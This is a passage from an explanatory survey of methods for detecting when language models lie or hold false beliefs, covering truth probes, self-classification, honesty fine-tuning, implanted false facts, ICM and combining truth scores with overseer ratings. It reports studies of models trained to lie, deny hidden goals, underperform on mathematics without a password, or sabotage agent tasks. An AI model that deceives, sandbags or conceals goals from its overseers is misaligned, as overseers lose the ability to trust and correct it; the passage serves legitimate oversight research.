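When the details didn't include the feature, the model couldn't know whether the product had it. RLHF therefore produced both lies and confident claims made in ignorance, and a customer couldn't tell them apart. A truth classifier should distinguish them, and the "neither" label of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad makes that possible. The label applies when, given what the model knows, a statement and its negation both have probabilities below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it would apply to "cakes bake at 450°F"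 if the model gave that statement a probability of 0.5. An ordinary classifier's score of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the model may be uncertain or the classifier may be unable to read its activations. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore use conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set with several labels indicates uncertainty. But the guarantee assumes that new statements resemble those used to calibrate the method, and the questions that overseers get wrong may not.

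The quirky models and the models that Jayabahu rewarded for deceiving rivals also lied only in some contexts, and the truth could still be read from their activations. But these models had to give correct answers to Alice or to allies, so training rewarded keeping the truth available. Overseers who share a misconception would reward the same false answer in every context, so their training would not provide that incentive.

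### Knowledge that appears only under a condition

In one setting, Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 on competition mathematics problems to imitate the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 when the prompt contained a password and the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 otherwise. They counted the model as lying on a problem if it was right at least 75% of the time with the password and its accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points without it.

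These wrong answers may not be lies, since the model gives them whenever the password is absent, which is almost always. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the model recognised its errors even without the password. When they quoted its solutions back to it and asked whether these contained false statements, its judgments had an AUROC of 0.87. When they had it write the user's next message after an incorrect solution, the message acknowledged the error 77% of the time.

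The model reported an error after 77% of wrong solutions, but also after 40% of correct ones. If half of all solutions were wrong, such a report would raise the chance that a particular solution was wrong from 50% to only 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.40), or about 66%. Some of the reports may reflect a general tendency to report errors whether or not the solution is wrong.

Wang and colleagues call their evidence "significant—but not definitive" because three other explanations remain plausible:

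- The model believes its wrong answers.
- Its beliefs depend on the context, and none of them is its general belief.
- It is confused while solving the problem and recognises the error only later.

The AUROC of 0.87 is evidence against the first possibility, since a model that believed its wrong answers should not be able to pick them out so well. It is weaker evidence against the last, because checking a finished solution can be easier than writing a correct one. Wang and colleagues would still call a confused answer a lie, since their definition requires only that the model generally knows better, even if it doesn't represent the answer as false at that moment.

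If the model that says 450°F represents the error only when it checks its work, a truth classifier may be unable to detect the error from activations recorded while the model writes the answer. The classifier has a better chance with activations recorded while the model considers whether a quoted answer is correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that putting the model into that state may be essential for detecting such lies.

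### Training that replaces the belief

The cake example comes from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set out to change what models believe. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, that described a world where the fact was true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained the model to predict the words of both.

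The models usually relied on the false facts in related tasks as well as repeating them, except for the most obviously false ones. For example, the researchers asked a model trained on the cake documents to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, to see whether it assumed 450°F. The models also mostly kept to the false facts when they were told that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and when another model argued with them over four turns. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one example, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

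Slocum and colleagues then trained an ordinary truth classifier on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. For most facts, it classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false. A developer who used this classifier to choose between 350°F and 450°F would choose the implanted answer, 450°F.

Reading a model's beliefs can't correct a false label that the model has come to believe. The model's honest answer will then repeat the overseers' error, and even a truth classifier that reads the belief perfectly will return the same error.

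Some trace of the original training may survive. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a classifier to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. It correctly labelled most of the implanted false facts as false, but misclassified all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

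However, a trace that separates implanted facts from others doesn't show that the model disbelieves them. The researchers found that some features used by a classifier of this kind were active on hypothetical scenarios and others on normal-looking text. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the classifier may have partly detected their style. A misconception that a model learned from millions of ordinary web pages may leave no such trace. Training this stricter classifier also required other implanted falsehoods with known labels, and overseers can't label errors they don't know about.

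These experiments suggest that rewarding a false answer in some contexts tends to change what a model says, while training it on many varied documents that present the answer as fact can change what it represents as true. Training on overseers' judgments seems more like rewarding false answers. But overseers' misconceptions often come from the same culture as the model's training text, so the model may have learned them before any overseer judged its answers.

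### Whether a model has one belief to read

One of the models in *Believe It or Not* learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law, when the real law is an inverse square. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the false law, it correctly identified it as false. It's not clear which law this model believes.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* why further questions might not settle what a model believes. Anything a prompt includes or omits can affect the answer, so asking the model what it really thinks only creates another context with its own effect. Studies of people face a similar problem. In Tversky and Kahneman's framing experiments, people chose differently depending on how the researchers described the same options, but some economists reply that the participants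 may have drawn reasonable conclusions from the wording.

Economists can at least give people a reason to report their beliefs accurately. Someone who announces a probability x for an event might receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. A person who believes the probability is 70% expects 79 cents from saying so, but only 70 cents from claiming certainty. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the payment and may not care about money. They propose looking for beliefs inside the model instead, and set four standards for a representation to count as one:

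- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it gives the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite verdicts on a statement and its denial.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use: it helps to determine what the model outputs.

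Representations can meet each standard to varying degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein would ascribe beliefs to a model only as far as doing so is useful. On this view, there may be no complete answer to whether the gravity model believes in the inverse cube law, since it meets some of the requirements for belief but is only partly coherent.

The difficulty also affects how researchers identify lies. A model that says 350°F in one prompt and 450°F in another may not be lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the second prompt may have changed the model's belief, in which case both answers are honest. When Slocum and colleagues stated the false facts in a persuasive system prompt, without any training, the ordinary truth classifier again classed most of them as true and the original facts as false. Yet the model often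 abandoned the same claims when challenged. A truth score can therefore reflect what the prompt asserts, so a developer should avoid recording activations from prompts that repeat the overseers' view.

Wang and colleagues accept that a model may have different beliefs in two contexts without either being its real belief. As a working definition, they say a model believes a statement if it acts as if it believes it across many contexts. They consider this good enough in practice because the models they tested clearly contradicted themselves about statements with clear meanings.

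Selecting answers requires even less, only that the correct answer score higher than the incorrect one. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers without deciding what the model believes. A direction that barely affects the model's output, like the one in Jayabahu's game, would do badly on use but could still rank answers well. What the model believes matters again when a classifier fails, because the developer then has to work out whether the model didn't represent the right answer or the classifier missed it.

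None of the four standards protects against training that replaces a true belief with a false one. The accuracy standard applies only to questions where researchers can expect the model to be right, so a representation could meet it on questions about cities and arithmetic, satisfy the other three standards, and still classify 450°F as the correct temperature. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves note that developers control a model's evidence through its training data and could in principle trick it into holding terrible beliefs.

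### Tests that tell the states apart

Developers can look for the underlying state by changing the circumstances and comparing the answers. The likely results for the cake question, judging by the experiments above, are:

| Test | Contextual lie | Locked knowledge | Replaced belief | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove any sign of what the reader believes | 350°F | 450°F | 450°F | No reason to change |
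| Ask for code for a smart oven | 350°F, if the task creates no pressure to lie | Usually 450°F | 450°F | A guess |
| Quote "450°F" and ask for any mistakes | Often finds the mistake | Often finds the mistake | Usually defends it | Unreliable verdict |
| Argue against 450°F over several turns | Often gives way | May give way | Usually defends it | Likely to give way |

Changing the model's apparent incentives can also show what triggers a false answer. Smith and colleagues compare a model to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers to a user named Alice may likewise be reacting only to the name. To test this, a developer could tell the model that Alice already knows the right temperature or will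 be angry about a wrong one. If the model still gives its false answer of 450°F, the name is probably the trigger, and removing it may be enough to bring back the correct answer. If the answer changes, the developer should vary what the model thinks Alice believes or wants.

Applying a fact in a task is weaker evidence of belief than defending it when challenged. In the tests by Slocum and colleagues, models that had only read a false fact in the prompt used it in code and estimates about as readily as models trained on it, and the two differed mainly when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested models trained on a few hundred documents per fact to believe the fact only when the prompt stated it. These models held the belief more firmly than models that were only prompted, but they gave it up when someone argued against it over several turns. Models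 trained on 10,000 documents per fact to believe it regardless of the prompt resisted better.

These tests are easiest to interpret for someone who already knows the right temperature. The overseers in the example believe it is 450°F, so if the model answers 350°F in some contexts, they may conclude that it is wrong in those contexts. They can still use the disagreement to identify which question to check by other means, in this case by baking a cake at each temperature.

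If the model answers 450°F in every test, its belief may have been replaced, or it may be lying in every context. Its behaviour would be the same in both cases, and both would count as belief under the working definition of Wang and colleagues. A truth classifier could distinguish them, because the lie should receive a low score, unless training with a detector has taught the model to evade detection.

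## When reading activations beats asking the model

Before building a truth classifier, a developer can try simpler ways to find out what a model represents as true:

- Quote an answer back to the model in a new conversation and ask whether it contains anything false. This is called self-classification.
- Ask a yes–no question and compare the probabilities that the model gives "Yes" and "No", instead of looking only at the word it outputs.
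- Add a prompt that encourages honesty.
- Fine-tune the model on honest answers to unrelated questions, then ask it the questions that matter.

These methods rely on the model's output, so they fail if the model represents the right answer but doesn't give it even when asked. A truth classifier should do better in those cases. Experiments have found fewer of them than early work on probes suggested.

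### Asking models that lie

Wang and colleagues' study, published in November 2025 by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, is the broadest comparison of these methods. Wang and colleagues used five settings in which a Claude model gives false answers despite evidence that it knows better:

| Setting | What the model lies about | Why it lies | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|---|
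| Harm Pressure | Multiple-choice answers | The prompt implies that the user means harm | It answers correctly when the wording is neutral |
| Password Lock | Mathematics problems | Training, unless the prompt contains a password | It answers correctly with the password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Instructions in a cipher | Training to deny receiving them | It obeys the instructions |
| Auditing game | Its own hidden goal | Training to conceal the goal | It can reveal the goal when writing as another character |
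| MASK | Facts from its training or its prompt | A role, such as a campaign worker talking to a voter | It answers correctly without the role |

The model in the auditing game was trained on documents describing 52 invented biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and to deny doing so. It is hard to tell how much this model represents about its own goal, so nobody knows what score a perfect lie detector would achieve.

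In Harm Pressure, Claude often refused to answer, so the researchers started each response with an opening parenthesis to make Claude choose a letter. They kept only questions where the harmful wording turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so Claude's initial honesty rate was zero.

To label the responses in the cipher, auditing and MASK settings, Wang and colleagues gave a Claude judge the information needed to recognise a lie, such as the decoded instruction. The methods under test received neither this information nor any labels for these settings.

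Self-classification had an average AUROC of 0.82, even though three of the five models were trained to lie. These models gave false answers in certain conversations but often recognised them as false when asked to check a transcript. But Wang and colleagues made little effort to build models that would defend their lies everywhere, and self-classification would probably do worse on such models.

To fine-tune the model for honesty, the researchers generated about 10,000 system prompts that encourage deception. One has the model act as a car technician who plays down serious faults. When a user asks whether the technician has deceptive goals, the model admits it in the training response. In other examples, the model has already told a driver that grinding brakes are safe, and then admits that this was false.

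Without any intervention, the models answered honestly 27% of the time on average. Honesty fine-tuning raised this to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on code, ordinary instructions or web text had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the improvement didn't come simply from the models losing their ability to lie.

The combination reached about 80% or more in Harm Pressure, MASK and the cipher setting. It recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance in Password Lock. The auditing game was the hardest, with 36% honesty after fine-tuning and 10% with prompting alone. Adding random noise to the activations worked very well in Password Lock but rarely helped in the other settings.

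In every setting except the cipher one, four responses to the best honesty prompt were more likely to include an honest answer than one response from the fine-tuned model. If each response were independently honest 10% of the time, for example, at least one of four would be honest 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time. But somebody still has to recognise the honest response, and ranking sampled answers by truth score is meant to solve that problem.

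The best lie detector in the study was the model fine-tuned for honesty and given an honesty prompt. It classified quoted transcripts with an average AUROC of 0.88. Most versions flagged about 5% of responses to ordinary requests, and some of the flagged responses contained errors.

### Why the probes did badly

Wang and colleagues first tried to reproduce the deception probe that had reached an AUROC of 0.964 on role-playing lies with Llama 3.3 70B. The closest equivalent on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 0.696. Training and testing on only the last token of each response raised the best result to 0.816. Asking the model whether it had lied, then reading its activations at the answer, didn't help overall.

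The researchers stopped working on linear probes after poor results on MASK and the auditing game, so they have no average across all five settings to compare with self-classification's 0.82.

A method that read activations gave the best result in Harm Pressure. Using a sparse autoencoder on Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers found a single feature that represents a correct multiple-choice answer, and a lie detector built on it was perfectly accurate. The feature is useful only for multiple-choice questions, and someone had to find it and recognise its relevance. Wang and colleagues suggest that future detectors could choose a technique to suit each situation, since a model may represent different kinds of lie in different ways.

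They also warn against reading too much into their negative results. Probes have already helped in safety audits of leading models, honesty may be harder to read from activations than other concepts, and the methods that failed might work with more development.

### Common misconceptions

Probes have a much larger advantage on questions that tempt a model to repeat a popular falsehood. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested eleven models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed around common misconceptions. The table gives AUROC for the four models on which they compared probes with other methods:

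| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer is true. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. A model that confidently repeats the same misconception looks reliable by both measures.

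The advantage disappeared on ordinary questions. On Qwen2-7B, P(True) reached 0.93–0.95 on science, common-sense and fact-checking datasets, while a simple classifier of activations reached 0.91–0.97. Cho and colleagues therefore don't claim that reading activations is better in general.

The TruthfulQA comparison also favours the supervised probes, because they learned from correct labels for other TruthfulQA questions, while the output-based methods had no labels. But CCS, which fit its direction without truth labels, did much better than P(True) on both 7-billion-parameter models. So at least part of the probes' advantage on those models seems to come from the activations rather than the labels.

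A developer might need only a few correct labels. On GPT-2, a classifier that compared a new answer's activations with the averages for true and false answers reached an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 labels, about 90% of its score with all the labels. But the labels must be for the right kind of question. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39–0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets raised this to 0.73–0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters, but those averages measure transfer to ordinary questions. A developer whose overseers share a misconception needs transfer from ordinary questions to misconceptions.

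### A misplaced threshold

A probe can also appear to reveal hidden knowledge when the model's output probabilities already contain it. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with direct questions on two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate on all three datasets, by about 1 to 21 percentage points, but only one dataset had many cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. The probes' main advantage was that their probabilities matched how often they were right.

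The probes had also learned from many labelled examples, while the models had seen none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, asking the fine-tuned model was 6.9 and 4.0 points more accurate than probing the original model on two datasets, and 1.7 points less accurate on the third.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced the difference to its source. They asked models whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises and calculated the margin

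m = log p(YES) − log p(NO)

If the model must choose one of the two words, it says YES whenever m is above zero. Suppose it judges six conclusions:

| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 5.0 | YES | YES |
| B | Yes | 4.2 | YES | YES |
| C | Yes | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| D | No | 2.6 | YES | NO |
| E | No | 1.8 | YES | NO |
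| F | No | 1.0 | YES | NO |

The model answers YES for all six conclusions and is right half the time. But every valid conclusion has a higher margin for YES than every invalid one, so raising the threshold from 0 to 3 makes the model's own output classify all six correctly. A probe that did the same would therefore not show that the model had knowledge missing from its output.

Something similar happened with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. It said YES to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were valid. A probe trained on arguments with other logical structures had an AUROC of 0.964, but the margin alone reached 0.887. The margin therefore accounted for (0.887 − 0.5) / (0.964 − 0.5), or about 83%, of the probe's apparent advantage.

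Moving the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers could also set the threshold without labels by using the median margin, which worked equally well because they knew that half the conclusions were valid. A developer who didn't know the proportion of true answers couldn't rely on the median. A threshold fitted to one wording also transferred less well to other wordings.

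Putting four solved examples in the prompt had almost the same effect and raised accuracy to 82%, mainly by moving the margins towards zero. When the model reasoned before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2%, compared with 89.8% for the probe.

For a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.980 for the margin and 0.989 for the probe. The model's written answers were 84.8% accurate, partly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Using the margin to choose between YES and NO, with an adjusted threshold, was 94.2% accurate.

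The threshold can't explain the results on TruthfulQA. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. If P(True) has an AUROC of 0.53, no threshold will make it useful. A developer choosing between two answers to one question needs only a score that ranks the correct one higher, not a threshold.

Villuri and colleagues propose comparing the two AUROCs to diagnose a model whose answers are no better than guessing:

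| AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Similar | The threshold is in the wrong place | Move the threshold or add solved examples |
| About 0.5 | High | The output doesn't reflect what the activations contain | Read the activations |
| About 0.5 | About 0.5 | The probe found no answer to read | Use another source |

In a test that asked where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid, the 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin and the probe had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.58, little better than chance. On paths of two or three moves, they had AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.70, a larger advantage for the probe than on the logic questions.

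The output can also rank answers in the wrong order, which no threshold will fix. When the researchers asked for arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, one arrangement gave Qwen3-4B a margin AUROC of 0.03, meaning it ranked almost every invalid conclusion above the valid ones. All these experiments used artificial tasks and models of at most 8 billion parameters, none trained to conceal its answers. A model rewarded for a particular falsehood could also give that falsehood a high margin.

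### Finding labels that fit together

Questions to a model don't have to be asked one at a time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which labels a whole set of questions together. It looks for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. The score of a labelled set D is

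U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) sums the log probabilities the model gives each label when its prompt contains all the other labelled questions. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), the method could score well by marking every answer "True", since each label would then be easy to predict.

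Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few questions, typically eight.
2. It picks a question and gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it compares the consistent ways to label the two questions and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T decreases during the search.

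With d = 2, the search accepts a change 82% of the time when T is 10, but only 14% of the time when T is 1. It can therefore escape from a poor set of labels early on, then settle as T falls. Developers then use the final labels as examples in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them.

Training on ICM's labels worked about as well as training on correct labels for TruthfulQA and school mathematics problems. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because the questions target misconceptions. Wen and colleagues doubted their results at first, so they removed all the labels from the file and repeated the experiments, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code.

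ICM also outperformed human labels on a task where the model was better than people, which was to identify which of two blog posts a man wrote. People were right about 60% of the time. ICM was right about 80% of the time, the same as training on correct labels. In a larger test, the researchers used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on conversation and safety but lower on mathematics and programming.

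ICM can find only concepts that the model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this using pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not have known about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

A more serious failure would be to find a different concept whose labels fit together just as well. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares ICM's predictability score with the joint probability of the labels. The joint probability is calculated by predicting each label from only the earlier ones, whereas ICM predicts each label from all the others. Suppose a model gives the first of two labels a probability of 0.5 by itself, but each label completely determines the other. The joint probability is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, but ICM's score is the maximum because each label has a probability of 1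 given the other. A set of labels can get the best possible score even if the model initially considered it no more likely than an alternative.

If overseers share a misconception that affects many questions, labels that follow it could also predict one another well. ICM's consistency checks and extra conditions on CCS might then both fail to rule out those labels.

Tests by Canavan and colleagues give some indirect evidence of this problem. Instead of ICM, they tested a method of similar accuracy that needs less compute and repeatedly labels questions using the model's previous labels as examples. As with most of the other methods, its labels matched the political leaning of statements more closely than their accuracy. But when the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, it was the only label-free or easy-to-hard method whose labels weren't skewed towards whether the comments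 were toxic. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, since developers would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check the results against.

### Testing a lie detector

The results above depend on researchers knowing when a model is lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that current examples aren't good enough to evaluate a deception detector, because researchers often can't confidently label a response as honest or deceptive.

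Part of the solution is to test more kinds of lie. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) varies what models lie about and why. The lies may be about the world, information in the prompt or the model itself, and they may result from the prompt, training or the model's own motivation. In many of the settings, models generate the lies themselves without explicit pressure in the prompt. Wang and colleagues followed the same approach and based Harm Pressure on a setting from Liars' Bench.

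A detector may also succeed by using a clue unrelated to lying. If a model lies only when told to, the detector could learn to recognise obedience. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) adds training examples in which the prompt tells the model to answer "No" whatever the question. The factually correct answer is labelled "honest" even when it is "Yes", which disobeys the instruction. These examples separate honesty from obedience and from what the model is likely to say.

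Visible features of the text can provide another shortcut. When Villuri and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write its own conclusions, a classifier using ten such features, including length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The model's errors were often unfinished sentences, so the probe's success was not evidence of hidden knowledge.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to avoid both problems by training on 28 varied groups of examples and testing on lies that nobody could identify from the text. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement:

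- The conversation clearly shows that the statement is true.
- The model usually gives it as its answer once a pressure to say otherwise is removed.
- The model did well in training that required it to learn the statement.

The 163,016 training examples come almost entirely from cases where the conversation or well-known facts show whether the model is lying. The tests used models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two such models can make exactly the same denial when only one of them is lying.

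One model was trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with other users. The probe separated its false denials to business customers from honest denials of goals it didn't have, with an AUROC of 0.997. With other users, the AUROC was 0.75, and at a strict threshold the probe caught only 2% of the denials the researchers expected to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in those conversations. They offer a similar explanation for the probe's AUROC of 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics. That figure rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

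That explanation is plausible, but when a probe disagrees with a label, either could be wrong, and researchers who correct the labels to match the probe can no longer use them to test it. The tests were also easier than ordinary use would be. In the hidden-goal tests, the researchers kept only lies that a monitor had detected in the models' written reasoning and honest denials it had not flagged. For politically sensitive questions, they kept only answers a judge rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

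### Where each approach has won

*Telling FIBS* uses larger models and stronger probes than the earlier studies, so its comparison gives the best indication of when reading activations still improves on asking the model. The probes read the model's activations after it answers "Yes" or "No" to a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and the score is the difference between their readings for the two answers. Self-report asks the same question but compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers.

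On the eight hidden-goal models, the median AUROC was 0.908 for the most flexible probe and 0.913 for self-report. Reading the activations therefore gave no advantage over reading the answer's probability, although the models' denials were useless as evidence. In another test, a hint in the prompt led models to change answers they had given consistently. The probe and self-report were both almost perfect on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, but the probe did better on the 2-billion-parameter version and on two of the Nemotron-3 models.

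The probes had a clearer advantage in detecting sabotage by AI agents during long computer tasks. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each of three large models detected more harmful steps than self-report or a separate language model reading the agent's actions. For Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe's detection rate was 25–28 percentage points higher than the separate model's, and probes take far less compute to run. However, the agents had been told to commit sabotage, so the result may not extend to agents that choose to do it themselves.

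Taken together, these studies suggest the following choices:

| Situation | What has worked best | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The model lies in some contexts but admits it in others | Honesty fine-tuning with an honesty prompt | A model could learn to defend its lies |
| The model gives nearly the same answer to every question | Output probabilities with an adjusted threshold | Needs some labels or the share of true answers |
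| The questions involve common misconceptions, and some have correct labels | A supervised probe | Labels for ordinary questions may not be enough |
| The model already recognises the relevant concept, but there are no labels | ICM | It may find another consistent view |
| There are many actions to check and few false alarms are acceptable | A probe trained on varied falsehoods | Tested on agents instructed to misbehave |

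A developer can also combine methods that make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the probe's probability and the model's own, using 500 labelled examples to choose the weight. The average was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six tests, and on science questions it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%.

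## Selecting answers with truth scores

Liu and colleagues' weighted average is one of several ways to turn truth scores into a choice. Suppose a model gives three answers to a question, and a developer has the overseer's rating and a truth score for each:

| Answer | Overseer's rating | Truth score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| C | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

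The developer has four main options:

- Take the answer with the highest truth score, which is C. This ignores the overseer.
- Reject answers whose truth score is below a threshold. A threshold of 0 leaves B and C, and the overseer prefers B. A threshold of 2 leaves nothing, so the developer must generate more answers or give none.
- Add the truth score to the overseer's rating, which selects B.
- Compare the two favourites. The overseer prefers A and the classifier prefers C, so the developer sends the question to a trusted reviewer, such as an expert with time to look up the answer.

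### Combining two judges

The case for adding scores comes from probability theory. Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely to be correct before anyone judges them. If a judge is right with probability p, a verdict for A adds log(p / (1 − p)) to the log-odds that A is correct, and a verdict for B subtracts the same amount. With two judges, the contributions add up:

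log(P(A) / P(B)) = ± log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) ± log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

An overseer who is right 80% of the time contributes 1.39 to the log-odds of the answer they choose, and a classifier that is right 85% of the time contributes 1.73. If both choose A, the total is 3.12, so A has a 96% chance of being correct. If they disagree, the difference is 0.35, so the classifier's answer has a 59% chance.

With these fixed figures, the combination always picks the classifier's answer when the two disagree, so it is no more accurate than the classifier alone. Combining them helps when the classifier's confidence varies between questions. If its score on one question implies only a 60% chance of being right, it contributes 0.41, and the combination picks the overseer's answer, which has a 73% chance of being right.

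A truth score from logistic regression, w·h + b, estimates the log-odds that an answer is true. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' rewards is also a log-odds, but of the overseer preferring one answer to the other. Because these are different quantities, a developer who adds a truth score to a reward has to choose how much weight to give each.

The rule also assumes that the overseer and the classifier make errors independently. If the classifier is wrong more often on questions the overseer gets wrong than on other questions, their agreement is weaker evidence than the rule implies.

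### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. The overseer is right on 800 and wrong on the other 200, which all involve the same misconception. A classifier is right on 85% of each group, so it disagrees with the overseer on 120 of the 800 questions and 170 of the 200. A perfect reviewer who checks those 290 disagreements corrects 170 of the overseer's errors. The overseer and the classifier are both wrong on the remaining 30 questions, so 970 of the final answers are correct.

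The result changes if the classifier does worse on the misconceptions:

| Classifier on the 200 misconceptions | Questions reviewed | Correct after review | Correct if the classifier decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 85% | 120 + 170 = 290 | 970 | 850 |
| Right on 50% | 120 + 100 = 220 | 900 | 780 |
| Copies the overseer | 120 + 0 = 120 | 800 | 680 |

When the classifier copies the overseer's errors, the reviewer checks 120 questions and finds that the overseer was right every time, so the number of correct answers stays at 800. The log-odds rule would still assign a 96% chance of being correct to answers on which the classifier and overseer agree, although only 680 of those 880 answers, or 77%, are correct.

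Only the classifier's accuracy on the 200 misconceptions affects the number of correct answers after review. Its accuracy on the other 800 questions affects how many reviews the developer needs. A classifier that is right on 99% of the 800 questions but copies the overseer on the 200 has an overall accuracy of 79%, yet reviewing its disagreements with the overseer corrects nothing. A classifier that is right on only 60% of both groups leads to 920 correct answers, although it requires 440 reviews. Having errors that are independent of the overseer's can therefore matter more than overall accuracy.

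A developer can't tell the three classifiers in the table apart using trusted examples, because all three are right on 85% of the questions that the overseer gets right. Reviewing disagreements doesn't settle it either, because if the reviewer always sides with the overseer, the overseer may be making no errors or the classifier may be copying them. Checking a random sample of agreements would help, since about 4% of agreements are wrong with the independent classifier, compared with 23% when the classifier copies the overseer. These checks only work if the reviewer doesn't share the misconception, since a reviewer who did would leave the total at 800 in every case.

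### Ranking many answers to one question

Most selection experiments use a single probe to rank answers from the same model. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one with the highest truth score. They trained the probe on answers labelled correct or incorrect, using activations at the last token of the answer itself, such as the end of a name within a longer sentence. On trivia questions, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.85 at this position, compared with 0.71 at the end of the whole response.

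They grouped the trivia questions by how the model's 30 answers varied. The default answer in the table comes from choosing the most probable token at each step.

| Pattern in the 30 answers | Default answer correct | Most frequent answer correct | Highest-scoring answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct, with some errors | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| The same wrong answer at least half the time, the right one at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |
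| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, including the right one | 23% | 38% | 56% |
| All questions | 63% | 67% | 71% |

The second row is the most relevant to systematic error. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe chose Blaenavon, which is correct. The majority vote scores 0% in this row by definition, so the default answer's 11% is a fairer comparison.

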